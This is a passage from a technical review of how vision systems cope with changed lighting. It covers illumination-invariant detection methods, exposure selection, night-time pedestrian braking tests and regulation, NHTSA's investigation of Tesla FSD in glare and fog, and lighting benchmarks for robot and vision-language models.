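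Street lamps and headlights create bright patches that the matte model leaves out. *FRBNet* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds them by multiplying the matte brightness by 1 + H, where H is the relative strength of the highlight. The log ratio between red and green then contains an unwanted term, log(1 + H_R) − log(1 + H_G). FRBNet splits the log ratio into patterns of different fineness and direction, removes the constant part, and learns how much of each remaining pattern to keep. The derivation assumes that H is small and always below 1, which would not hold in the glare around a headlight.

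| Method | ExDark, older detector (YOLOv3) | ExDark, newer detector (TOOD) | Outlining objects in night streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 71.0 | 72.5 | 50.8 |
| Brightening with DarkIR (2025) | 68.2 | 72.0 | Not tested |
| YOLA | 72.7 | 75.2 | 58.7 |
| FRBNet | 74.9 | 75.4 | 61.6 |

The last column gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent. FRBNet clearly outperforms YOLA with the older detector and in the street scenes, but only barely with the newer detector. Both modules are tiny, with 8,000 to 9,000 parameters. Sun and colleagues report that FRBNet slowed the detector only from about 96 to 90 images per second.

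The newest approach uses an image generator instead of arithmetic. In *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted a four-billion-parameter generator to redraw each picture in neutral, even light. They relit all of ExDark and trained YOLOv3 on the relit images. The detector scored 87.1, compared with 76.6 for the best earlier method on the same split of the data. FRBNet's 74.9 comes from a different split, so the exact difference between it and the relighting method is unknown, but most of the 12-point gap is probably real.

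In simulated driving scenes, relighting raised the detector's score in fog from 54.4 to 80.7 but lowered it from 90.7 to 81.2 under an overcast sky, where the detector already did well. The generator that relights the images sometimes invents details, such as altered lettering, and takes 62 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.7 for the detector alone. Xu and colleagues therefore propose relighting only when the detector's highest confidence falls below 0.3. On recorded simulator drives at sunset, this rule would have switched the generator on for 0.4% of frames. They have not yet tested the rule with the simulated car responding to the result.

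### Changing the capture

None of these methods can recover detail that the sensor failed to record, though a generator can guess at it and a different exposure can capture it. Lens, which Baek and colleagues introduced with ImageNet-ES Diverse, therefore photographs the scene at several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The model classifies every capture, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its top label. This requires no training or correct labels.

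| Model | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, Lens | Prints, auto exposure | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-50, altered training images | 53.2% | 83.1% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 62.0% | 83.5% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| OpenCLIP, largest | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2, largest | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |

EfficientNet-B3 with Lens did better than the largest OpenCLIP model under auto exposure in both collections, although OpenCLIP has about 50 times as many parameters.

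Confidence is an imperfect guide because a model can be confident and wrong. On the prints, ResNet-50 was right at one or more settings for 63.1% of the captures, but with Lens it was right for only 43.3%. In the cases that make up the difference, it was more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, though some of the right answers were presumably luck. Four scores designed to detect unfamiliar images were worse guides than confidence. On the screen, ResNet-18 reached 47% to 53% accuracy with these scores, compared with 73.8% with confidence.

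Taking all 27 captures requires 2.41 seconds. Using only the 18 shortest exposures cuts this to 0.16 seconds. With those exposures, ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen hardly changed (73.7%), but its accuracy on the prints, which need long exposures, fell from 34.6% to 25.1%. These times are the sums of the shutter times, so they exclude the time needed to change camera settings and classify the captures.

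A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 2 metres in 0.16 seconds and 33 metres in 2.41 seconds, so the captures would show different scenes. An exposure of a quarter of a second would also blur the car. Baek and colleagues tested only still pictures and left changing scenes to future work. They suggest that fast applications will need methods that choose one or two promising settings.

In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a written label. They first released their method, MVP, in December 2025. MVP keeps the five captures whose early features are statistically closest to those of ImageNet pictures. It uses features rather than confidence to choose captures because the researchers found that Lens's wrong choices often had internal features unlike those of ordinary photographs.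 MVP then makes 64 cropped or flipped versions of each kept capture, selects the 3% with the most decisive predictions, and takes a majority vote.

MVP reached 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on the prints, compared with 84.4% and 64.7% for Lens with the same version of CLIP. Most of the improvement on the screen seems to come from the voting. When Im and colleagues didn't select captures first and considered versions of all 27 for the vote, accuracy was still 87.3% on the screen and 66.4% on the prints. With six captures, it was 86.7% and 63.8%. Im and colleagues recommend the method for still scenes where precision matters more than speed, such as automated inspection.

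### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Lighting change it cancels or corrects | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | One scaling and offset for the whole image | Average brightness and overall contrast |
| Local normalisation | Scaling and offsets that vary slowly | Brightness of large plain areas; amplifies noise there |
| Log derivatives | Slowly varying scaling, separately in each colour channel | One constant per channel; amplifies noise in the dark |
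| CIConv with W | Slowly varying intensity | Colour, and which side of an edge is brighter |
| Colour ratios, as in YOLA | Intensity, light colour and shading on matte surfaces | Edges between greys, unless the original image is added back |
| Generative relighting | Potentially any, with no guarantee | Accuracy in good light; may invent details |
| Lens and MVP | Too much or too little light at the sensor | Time, and reliability when the scene moves |

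Changes in the position of a light are the hardest to remove. Colour ratios cancel the resulting changes in shading, but only on coloured matte surfaces. A sharp shadow still produces an edge in a log-derivative image, and even the best exposure does not remove shadows. Gradient direction, a quasi-invariant, is less affected but discards edge strength.

Better captures and better training seem to help in different ways. On the prints, Lens raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 25.7 points, while training on more pictures and altered copies raised it by 18.6 points under auto exposure. Together they raised it by 47.5 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

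## Cars that drive in the dark and into glare

On US roads, 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras, radar or both to detect a person in the road and brakes if the driver does not. A system that worked equally well in any light would prevent many of these deaths.

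Crash records suggest that the first generations of automatic pedestrian braking did not reduce crashes on dark roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compared cars with and without the feature. Cars with it had over a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but there was no difference at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). The car site MotorBiscuit reports that the study covered roughly 1,500 crashes and that the systems also made no significant difference at 50 mph or more. Unlit roads are often fast roads, so speed may partly explain why the systems didn't help there.

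### Braking for a dummy at night

A track test can hold speed constant and change the light. IIHS began testing pedestrian braking in daylight in 2019 and added a night test in 2022, which requires the light around the track to stay below 1 lux, about as much as a full moon gives. In one scenario, an adult dummy crosses the road as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph. In the other, the dummy walks along the edge of the lane as the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph. Testers repeat each run five times on a dry road, with low beams and again with high beams, and score the average reduction in speed. They give more weight to the beam that is more likely to be on in a real crash.

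The first 23 cars, all 2022 models, did much worse at night than by day:

| Night rating | Cars | Typical result at night |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 4 | Avoided the dummy in every test, or in all but the 37 mph one |
| Advanced | 7 | All hit the dummy at 37 mph; most avoided it in the other tests with high beams but struggled with low beams |
| Basic | 8 | Some avoided the dummy at lower speeds, none at the higher speed of either scenario |
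| No credit | 4 | Barely slowed, or did not slow, in several tests with either beam |

In daylight, 19 of the 23 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, compared with 11 at night. The comparison is not exact, because the daylight test has an extra scenario in which a child runs out from behind parked cars. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every night test.

Speed makes darkness harder to deal with, because a faster car has to detect the pedestrian from farther away. The distance it needs is

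d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 15 metres at 25 mph, 28 metres at 37 mph and 39 metres at 45 mph. Light from a headlamp spreads out with distance, so a pedestrian at 28 metres receives only about a quarter of the light that the same beam would deliver at 15 metres, and one at 39 metres about a seventh. Low beams also point down at the road, which leaves less light for the upper body. IIHS's ratings for camera systems therefore apply only to cars with the headlights it tested.

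Three Volkswagens in the group used only radar, which does not depend on visible light, so IIHS calculated their night ratings from their daylight results. All three were rated basic, so even if their braking was invariant to lighting, as this calculation assumes, it was mediocre.

High-visibility clothing does not reliably solve the problem either. When the motoring association AAA tested four cars with a robotic pedestrian wearing it, the results were mixed, according to the AASHTO Journal.

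In March, IIHS (2026) announced stricter requirements for its two awards. A car now needs a "good" rating for pedestrian braking to win the higher award and at least "acceptable" for the lower one, and the system must be standard equipment. Even so, 63 vehicles qualified, up from 48 at the same point in 2025. They include the Ford Explorer and two versions of the Volkswagen Atlas, all of which rated basic at night in 2022. Pedestrian braking has probably improved, but the announcement does not separate day from night, so the size of the gain in the dark is unclear.

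### The federal braking standard

Unlike an award, a federal standard is mandatory for carmakers. In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA estimated that the standard would each year save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries.

National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The pedestrian tests are run in both daylight and darkness, and the car may not touch the dummy. This no-contact requirement is stricter than IIHS's scoring, which gives credit for slowing down. Testing this way resembles measuring worst-case accuracy over two lighting conditions, since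 good braking by day cannot make up for a collision at night. The tests do not include glare from a low sun as a separate condition.

The standard originally gave most carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. Despite that title, the extension is only a proposal, with 60 days for public comment. The 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA completes the process, according to 110km.ru's *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026), a Russian report from December.

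The carmakers' association had already petitioned against the standard in June 2024 and challenged it in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025. In its new notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, NHTSA worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify their cars by 2029 and so be unable to sell them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially hard to understand while the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

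The weak night results support both positions. Poor braking in the dark makes the 2029 deadline harder to meet, but it also shows that cars without a binding requirement still perform badly in the conditions where most pedestrian deaths occur.

Land Line reports that truck drivers have complained of automatic brakes reacting to the shadow of an overpass. This is also a failure of invariance to lighting, but here the system brakes for an object that does not exist instead of missing a real one. Lowering the threshold for detecting a faint figure at night could cause more of these errors. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking as part of the proposal.

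Two other federal measures are unfinished. NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to federal car ratings from model year 2026 to model year 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), a February bill, would order NHTSA to amend the standard so that automatic braking works in daylight and low light across the standard's full range of pedestrian speeds.

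### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Neither IIHS's night test nor the darkness test in FMVSS 127 covers what a car does when the sun shines straight into its camera. The best public evidence on this comes from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. FSD uses only cameras to see the road. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view has become too poor.

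NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the case had grown to nine crashes, still with one death, and 3,203,754 vehicles. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reported that NHTSA was also checking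 whether six more crashes were related.

In the crashes reviewed for NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records contained further similar crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects that the true number is higher, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

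Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, because NHTSA has not published how far the cars drove in these conditions. People also crash when the sun blinds them, and the documents include no comparison with human drivers. NHTSA does not say how many of the nine crashes involved glare and how many involved fog or dust, so we cannot count them all as failures of lighting robustness. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that FSD repeatedly kept driving without a useful warning when visibility was too poor for its cameras.

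Tesla has offered two technical responses. The first is an update to the degradation detection system. Tesla began work on it on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

The second is what Tesla calls "direct photon-counting". In public statements, including an earnings call in April 2025, the company described it as a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Tesla also says that drivers must pay attention at all times and, in a footnote on its website, that FSD does not make the car autonomous.

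On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for a technical description of photon-counting, test results, and an assessment of whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash. It also asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asks Tesla to explain a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

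Another request concerns the accuracy of public statements, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

The investigation still appears to be open. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese report from September 2026, calls the current phase the last step before a decision on a recall, and neither a recall nor a closure seems to have been reported by early December.

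### Which of these conditions are changes of lighting

Darkness and glare are changes of lighting, whereas fog and dust put particles between the camera and the object. The particles block some of the object's light and scatter other light into the lens, so a model could be perfectly invariant to lighting and still fail in fog.

In its July letter, NHTSA instead defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. According to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness, wipers may clear rain, and adjusting the exposure may deal with light shining into the camera. Severe glare therefore counts as reduced visibility, as fog and dust do, when it prevents the car from getting a usable picture.

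Adjusting the exposure solves only part of the problem. A shorter exposure prevents clipping, but it also darkens the dark parts of the scene. Sunlight that scatters inside the windscreen and lens also spreads over the whole image. Suppose a dark car sends 100 photons to one pixel and the road beside it sends 200 to the next. Photon counts vary at random, so the difference of 100 has an uncertainty of about 17, and the edge of the car is clear. If scattered sunlight adds 10,000 photons to both pixels, the difference is still 100 but its uncertainty rises to about 142, so noise hides the edge even if neither pixel clips.

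Software can subtract the 10,000 photons but not their random variation. Averaging 100 such pairs of pixels would reduce the uncertainty to about 14 photons and make the edge detectable again, but only if the car covers that many pixels in the image. Averaging can therefore reveal nearby vehicles while distant ones stay hidden.

This limits what photon-counting could achieve. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw measurements instead of a finished picture. That would avoid losses from the tone curve and from clipping in later processing, so a real improvement in glare is plausible. But it could not restore detail where the sensor itself had clipped or remove the noise from scattered light, so it is unlikely to eliminate the problem. It would also do little to help detect an object whose light is blocked by dust.

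### When the image no longer holds the information

If darkness or glare has hidden a pedestrian from the camera, a model required to give the same answer as in good light has to guess. A more sensible requirement is that its answer in any light be either correct or "not visible". A system that always answered "not visible" would meet this requirement, so there must also be a limit on how often it gives that answer when the image is clear enough to answer correctly.

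The part of the system that gives the warning cannot be invariant to lighting, because it has to respond to glare and darkness. The metamorphic tests of driving models described earlier check that the steering angle stays the same after an edit. If the edit hides the road, a tester should instead check that the car slows down or alerts the driver.

False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous visibility is rare. Suppose it occurs in one of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 99% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 minutes, it would give about 100 false alarms and one correct one. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Raising its threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more real cases. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for data on this trade-off: the detector's thresholds, its correct and false alarms,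 its misses, and any changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking.

A warning also has to come early enough. The stopping formula gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within the distance its cameras can see. For a view of 40 metres and the same firm braking, the result depends on who has to react:

| Who brakes | Assumed delay | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 0.5 seconds | 46 mph |
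| A driver watching the road | 1.5 seconds | 34 mph |
| A driver who has to look up first | 2.5 seconds | 27 mph |

A warning just before impact leaves the driver no time to act, so a car that slows down as soon as visibility drops is safer than one that hands over control at full speed. Handing over also works only if someone is ready to take control. Soha reports that NBC News had found dozens of videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep, and that some owners use sunglasses or a folded banknote to defeat the camera that monitors them.

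FMVSS 127 has a related but weaker requirement that a car warn the driver of a malfunction that stops its automatic braking from meeting the standard. According to 110km.ru, the November 2026 proposal would test whether the warning appears within 15 seconds of the car starting or the fault occurring. That may be soon enough for a broken camera, but it would be far too late for a driver who comes over a hill into low sun, because a car at 60 mph travels about 400 metres in 15 seconds.

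Another sensor can make handing over unnecessary. Radar emits its own radio waves, so darkness and glare do not affect it, and fog affects it much less than it does a camera. Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses and also works in the dark, though fog and dust scatter them. Design News' *IIHS Flunks Half the Class in Nighttime Collision Avoidance* argues that automatic braking needs sensors of this kind to be effective at night. The radar-only Volkswagens are a reason for caution, because they rated only basic even though light does not affect their sensor. The Pathfinder, however, passed every one of IIHS's night tests.

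One of the internal documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency calls it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded, and NHTSA has asked for the test records and internal messages behind the document.

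## Robots and vision-language models under changed light

A classifier gives one label per image, so a tester can check each answer separately. A robot arm acts on a long series of images, and each movement changes what its cameras see next. If poor light makes the gripper close two centimetres away from a cube, the following images may show a situation that never occurred in training. Small drops in the success rate also compound over a task. A robot that completes each of ten steps 95% of the time finishes the whole task about 60% of the time. If a new lamp lowers the rate to 85% per step, it finishes only about 20%. Most tests count completed tasks instead of comparing movements, since several different paths can end with a cup on a plate.

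A vision-language model that detects almost nothing in a dark photograph of a home can still answer "living room" and often be right, because living rooms are common. To determine how much the model's accuracy depends on the photograph, a tester has to know how well it does without any image.

### Moderate changes of light in simulation

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten robot models, some of them versions of one another, on altered versions of the simulated LIBERO tasks. In the lighting tests, they varied the colour of the light that surfaces scatter, the direction of the lamp, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. In separate tests, they moved the fixed camera or started the arm in a different pose. The table gives success rates.

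| Model | Unaltered | Changed light | Moved camera | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fixed camera only | 95.3% | 68.2% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups | 97.6% | 91.6% | 57.9% | 30.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 73.0% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
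| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 4.0% | 41.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 30.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 87.9% | 58.3% | 36.7% |

On average, changed light lowered performance by 30 percentage points, a moved camera by 62 and a new starting pose by 60. A redder lamp and a camera that swings around the table can't be measured on a common scale, so the ranking depends partly on how large Fei and colleagues made each change. Individual losses under changed light ranged from 6 to 72 points.

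Fei and colleagues attribute much of this spread to a second camera on the robot's wrist, which sees the object from close up. When they blacked out the fixed camera, three models still completed 43% to 67% of tasks using the wrist view. With both views black, success fell almost to zero. Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT that differ in their cameras give a cleaner comparison. Changed light lowered success by 11 points with the wrist camera and by 27 points without it. But the version without it still completed 68.2% of tasks, compared with 4.4% for the original OpenVLA, which also lacks a wrist camera. OpenVLA-OFT is the same model with a newer fine-tuning method, so training seems to matter even more than the extra camera.

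Some of the robustness may come from the models making little use of what the camera shows. Success fell sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target objects, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where the objects were. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one, and when the instruction named a different object, it tended to fetch the original one. A robot arm that moves to a memorised position needs only a rough view of the object, so it could score well under changed light.

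Training on varied scenes improved success with a moved camera far more than success under changed light. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. On their final benchmark, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success under changed light had little room to improve and rose from 92.7% to 94.9%.

### Average light and the worst light

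The two tests used different sets of models and different lights, which partly explains why these losses are moderate while SmolVLA failed every attempt under the searched spotlight described earlier. SmolVLA was not among the ten models tested here, and the spotlight could be a saturated green or purple. OpenVLA was in both tests and performed very poorly in each.

How far a search can lower the success rate also depends on how failures are distributed across lights. Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks under each of 100 lights and succeeds 90% of the time. If every task fails under the same ten lights, a search only has to find one of them to bring success to zero. If each task instead fails under its own ten lights, scattered at random, no single light will bring success far below 90%. The spotlight search used one fixed setting for a group of tasks, so SmolVLA's failures must have been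 concentrated under certain lights.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, measured both quantities for the same models. They added a patch of light to the LIBERO scenes, defined by its position, radius and brightness, and excluded settings that would blind the camera. They compared random patches with patches found by a search. The success rates below are averages over four groups of tasks.

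| Model | Unaltered | Random light | Searched light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 62% | 37% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 74% | 52% |
| UniVLA | 92.7% | 87.5% | 65.5% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 95% | 88% |

UniVLA appeared nearly robust under random light, but its success rate fell another 22 points under the light found by the search. Even the worst light found had only a mild effect on π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under searched light was 26% on the group of longest tasks and 56% to 65% on the other groups. Errors that accumulate over a task would produce this pattern, but π0.5 does not show it.

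Liu, Ruan and colleagues also trained π0.5 on the harmful lighting settings they had found. Its failure rate fell from 12.3% to 6.3% under lighting chosen by the search, but rose by one percentage point in unaltered scenes.

### RoboLight and the addition of light

Testing real robots under many combinations of lamps is slow because each one needs new runs. In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the work by recording each movement under separate lights and adding the images together afterwards.

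This works because light is additive, the fact behind Belhumeur and Kriegman's illumination cone. A sensor counts photons, and those from the left lamp reach a pixel whether or not the right lamp is on:

I(left + right) = I(left) + I(right)

The rule covers shadows, highlights and light that bounces between objects.

Adding two ordinary image files, each taken with one lamp on, does not give the image taken with both on, because the tone curve makes stored values no longer proportional to light. Suppose each lamp alone gives a pixel a raw value of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Under the simple gamma curve, each file stores this as 90 out of 255. With both lamps on, the raw value is 0.2, which is stored as 123. Adding the two stored values gives 180, which corresponds to more than twice the true light. Clipping, or any change of exposure between the two shots, also makes the sum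 wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore added raw 16-bit images and applied white balance and gamma correction afterwards.

They built an enclosure with light-blocking curtains and eight programmable LED lamps. A person guided the arm through a task once, and the robot then repeated the recorded movement under each light. Three tasks exposed different weaknesses:

| Task | What changes | Why it is hard |
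|---|---|---|
| Stacking red, green and blue cubes | Colour of the light | A cube can almost vanish under light of its own colour |
| Hanging a toy doughnut on a stand | Direction of the light | Both objects cast strong shadows |
| Sorting silver objects from black ones | Strength of the light | Matte, glossy and metallic surfaces respond differently |

The collection has 2,800 real recordings, and mixing pairs of them in steps of 1% produced another 196,000. Mixing adds the light from the two recordings, so combining a scene lit from the left with one lit from the right gives two faint shadows, as two lamps would. It cannot produce the single shadow of a lamp in between. The objects also have to be in the same place in both recordings. Small slips in the grasp build up during a replay, so people had to inspect the recordings by hand.

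To check the mixtures, Jin and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy, a robot model that learns from demonstrations, on composed images and ran it under the real light that those images imitated. In 20 attempts at each of three tasks, it succeeded 13, 16 and 5 times. The same model trained on real recordings in that light succeeded 14, 19 and 7 times. Jin and colleagues call the results comparable, but the model trained on composed images succeeded less often on all three tasks, and 60 attempts per model are too few to rule out a loss of ten points or more.

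Modest changes to the lamps produced the more striking result. After the model had learned to stack cubes under purple light, Jin and colleagues halved the brightness of the blue light, the lamps on the right, or all the lamps. The table shows how often the robot completed each stage.

| Light | Red cube | Green cube | Blue cube (task complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80% | 70% | 70% |
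| Blue halved | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Right-hand lamps halved | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| All lamps halved | 50% | 25% | 20% |

With the right-hand lamps halved, the robot completed about half of its attempts at each of the first two stages and a third of those that remained, finishing two stacks out of 20. Most failures began with a misjudged position. The average error in locating the red cube rose from 12 to 27 millimetres, and the gripper often closed on nothing while the robot carried on stacking.

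Halving all the light lowers stored pixel values to about 73% under the simple gamma curve. When Saxena and colleagues darkened images to 70%, a similar change, vision-language models performed no worse. This robot model probably responded differently because it was trained from scratch under one kind of light, while the vision-language models had learned from huge collections of photographs.

### Questions about dark rooms

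*DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025; first released as *DarkEQA*) tests vision-language models with about 9,400 multiple-choice questions on views of 52 scanned homes. The questions cover the type of room and its uses, whether an object is present, an object's colour, and which object is closest. Fixed rules generated the answers from the labelled scans, so no other AI model influenced them.

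The researchers darkened each view in five steps, using linear light values rather than stored pixel values. One version only reduced the light, while another also simulated four kinds of sensor noise. As a separate check, they asked GPT-4o and people open-ended questions about the noisy images, taken from an existing benchmark, OpenEQA.

| Level | Light remaining | Stored value of a white pixel | GPT-4o, open questions | People, open questions |
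|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 255 | 75.0% | 85.1% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 136 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 1/16 | 72 | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 39 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 4 | 1/181 | 24 | 66.8% | 50.7% |
| 5 | 1/512 | 15 | Not tested | Not tested |

Every model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell as the light dimmed, and noise made the drop larger. The models were versions of LLaVA, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, which did best. Accuracies of 30% to 35% at the two darkest levels are close to the 33.35% expected from guessing, so they do not show that a model could use the image. At level 5, some models scored lower than GPT-4 did without the image.

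The wrong answers show two separate failures. At level 5, one LLaVA model answered "living room" to 67.0% of the questions about room type, though only 32.4% of the rooms were living rooms, which looks like a default answer. It also called 87.7% of objects black, when 15.0% were. Black fairly describes the pixels, but the model mistook dim light for dark surfaces, a simple case of the ambiguity between light and albedo. The model missed 89% of the objects present and wrongly reported only 5% of those absent, so darkness did not make it invent objects.

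Brightening the images first with a restoration program called DarkIR improved accuracy at levels 4 and 5 but reduced it at levels 1 to 3, where the models could still use the originals. A household robot would therefore need to estimate how dark the room is before deciding whether to brighten the image.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lost 8 points by level 4, while people lost 34. A program can read differences between pixel values that are too small for a person to see on a nearly black screen, but it can also guess plausibly about homes. There is no score for GPT-4o answering without images, so how much each contributed to its smaller loss is unknown. By the human standard that Hu and colleagues proposed, little of GPT-4o's loss would count as a failure.

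### Newer models and uneven light

In June 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on RoboStressBench, the robot-vision benchmark mentioned earlier. Of its 7,183 examples, 1,753 involve difficult lighting. The table gives scores for some of the models, including the two commercial ones.

| Model | Whole image too bright | Glare or highlights | Whole image too dark | Local shadow | All difficulties |
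|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.4% | 65.9% | 41.8% | 53.4% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 45.6% | 54.1% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5% | 71.3% | 60.1% | 56.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.6% | 70.6% | 57.6% | 55.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.5% | 57.7% | 38.4% | 45.6% | 43.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.5% | 59.1% | 37.8% | 37.0% | 32.9% |

Most of these models scored lower on images that were too dark overall than on images with glare in places. These are absolute scores, not drops from a baseline, and each column contains different questions, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with light. Stacked objects were harder than any of the lighting conditions, and GPT-5.5 scored 21.8% on them.

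The low scores of the commercial models need careful interpretation. Many tasks require the exact location of an object, and where the answer is a box, Wu and colleagues count it as correct only if it overlaps the true box by at least 95%. GPT-5.5 met that standard 15.0% of the time but reached 50% overlap 80.3% of the time. It also had the best score of all 16 models on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations. Answers were limited to 64 tokens (pieces of words), which may have lowered the scores of models that normally reason at length before answering. Both companies have released newer models since June, but comparable lighting scores for those do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

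Wu and colleagues also tried correcting the image first. Their system identifies the main difficulty, uses an image editor to reduce it, and gives the model both the original and edited images. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 43.2% to 49.0% across all kinds of difficulty, but they give no separate figure for lighting. The editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, was one of two used to produce the benchmark's 2,596 artificial examples, so part of the gain may come from the editor undoing the kind of changes it makes itself.

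### From simulated light to real lamps

Simulation predicts fairly well which robot models are better. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success at picking up objects, and *RoboLab* (2026) puts four models in the same order as a real-world ranking. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs under five visual and physical changes, and found that progress on the tasks agreed closely between the two.

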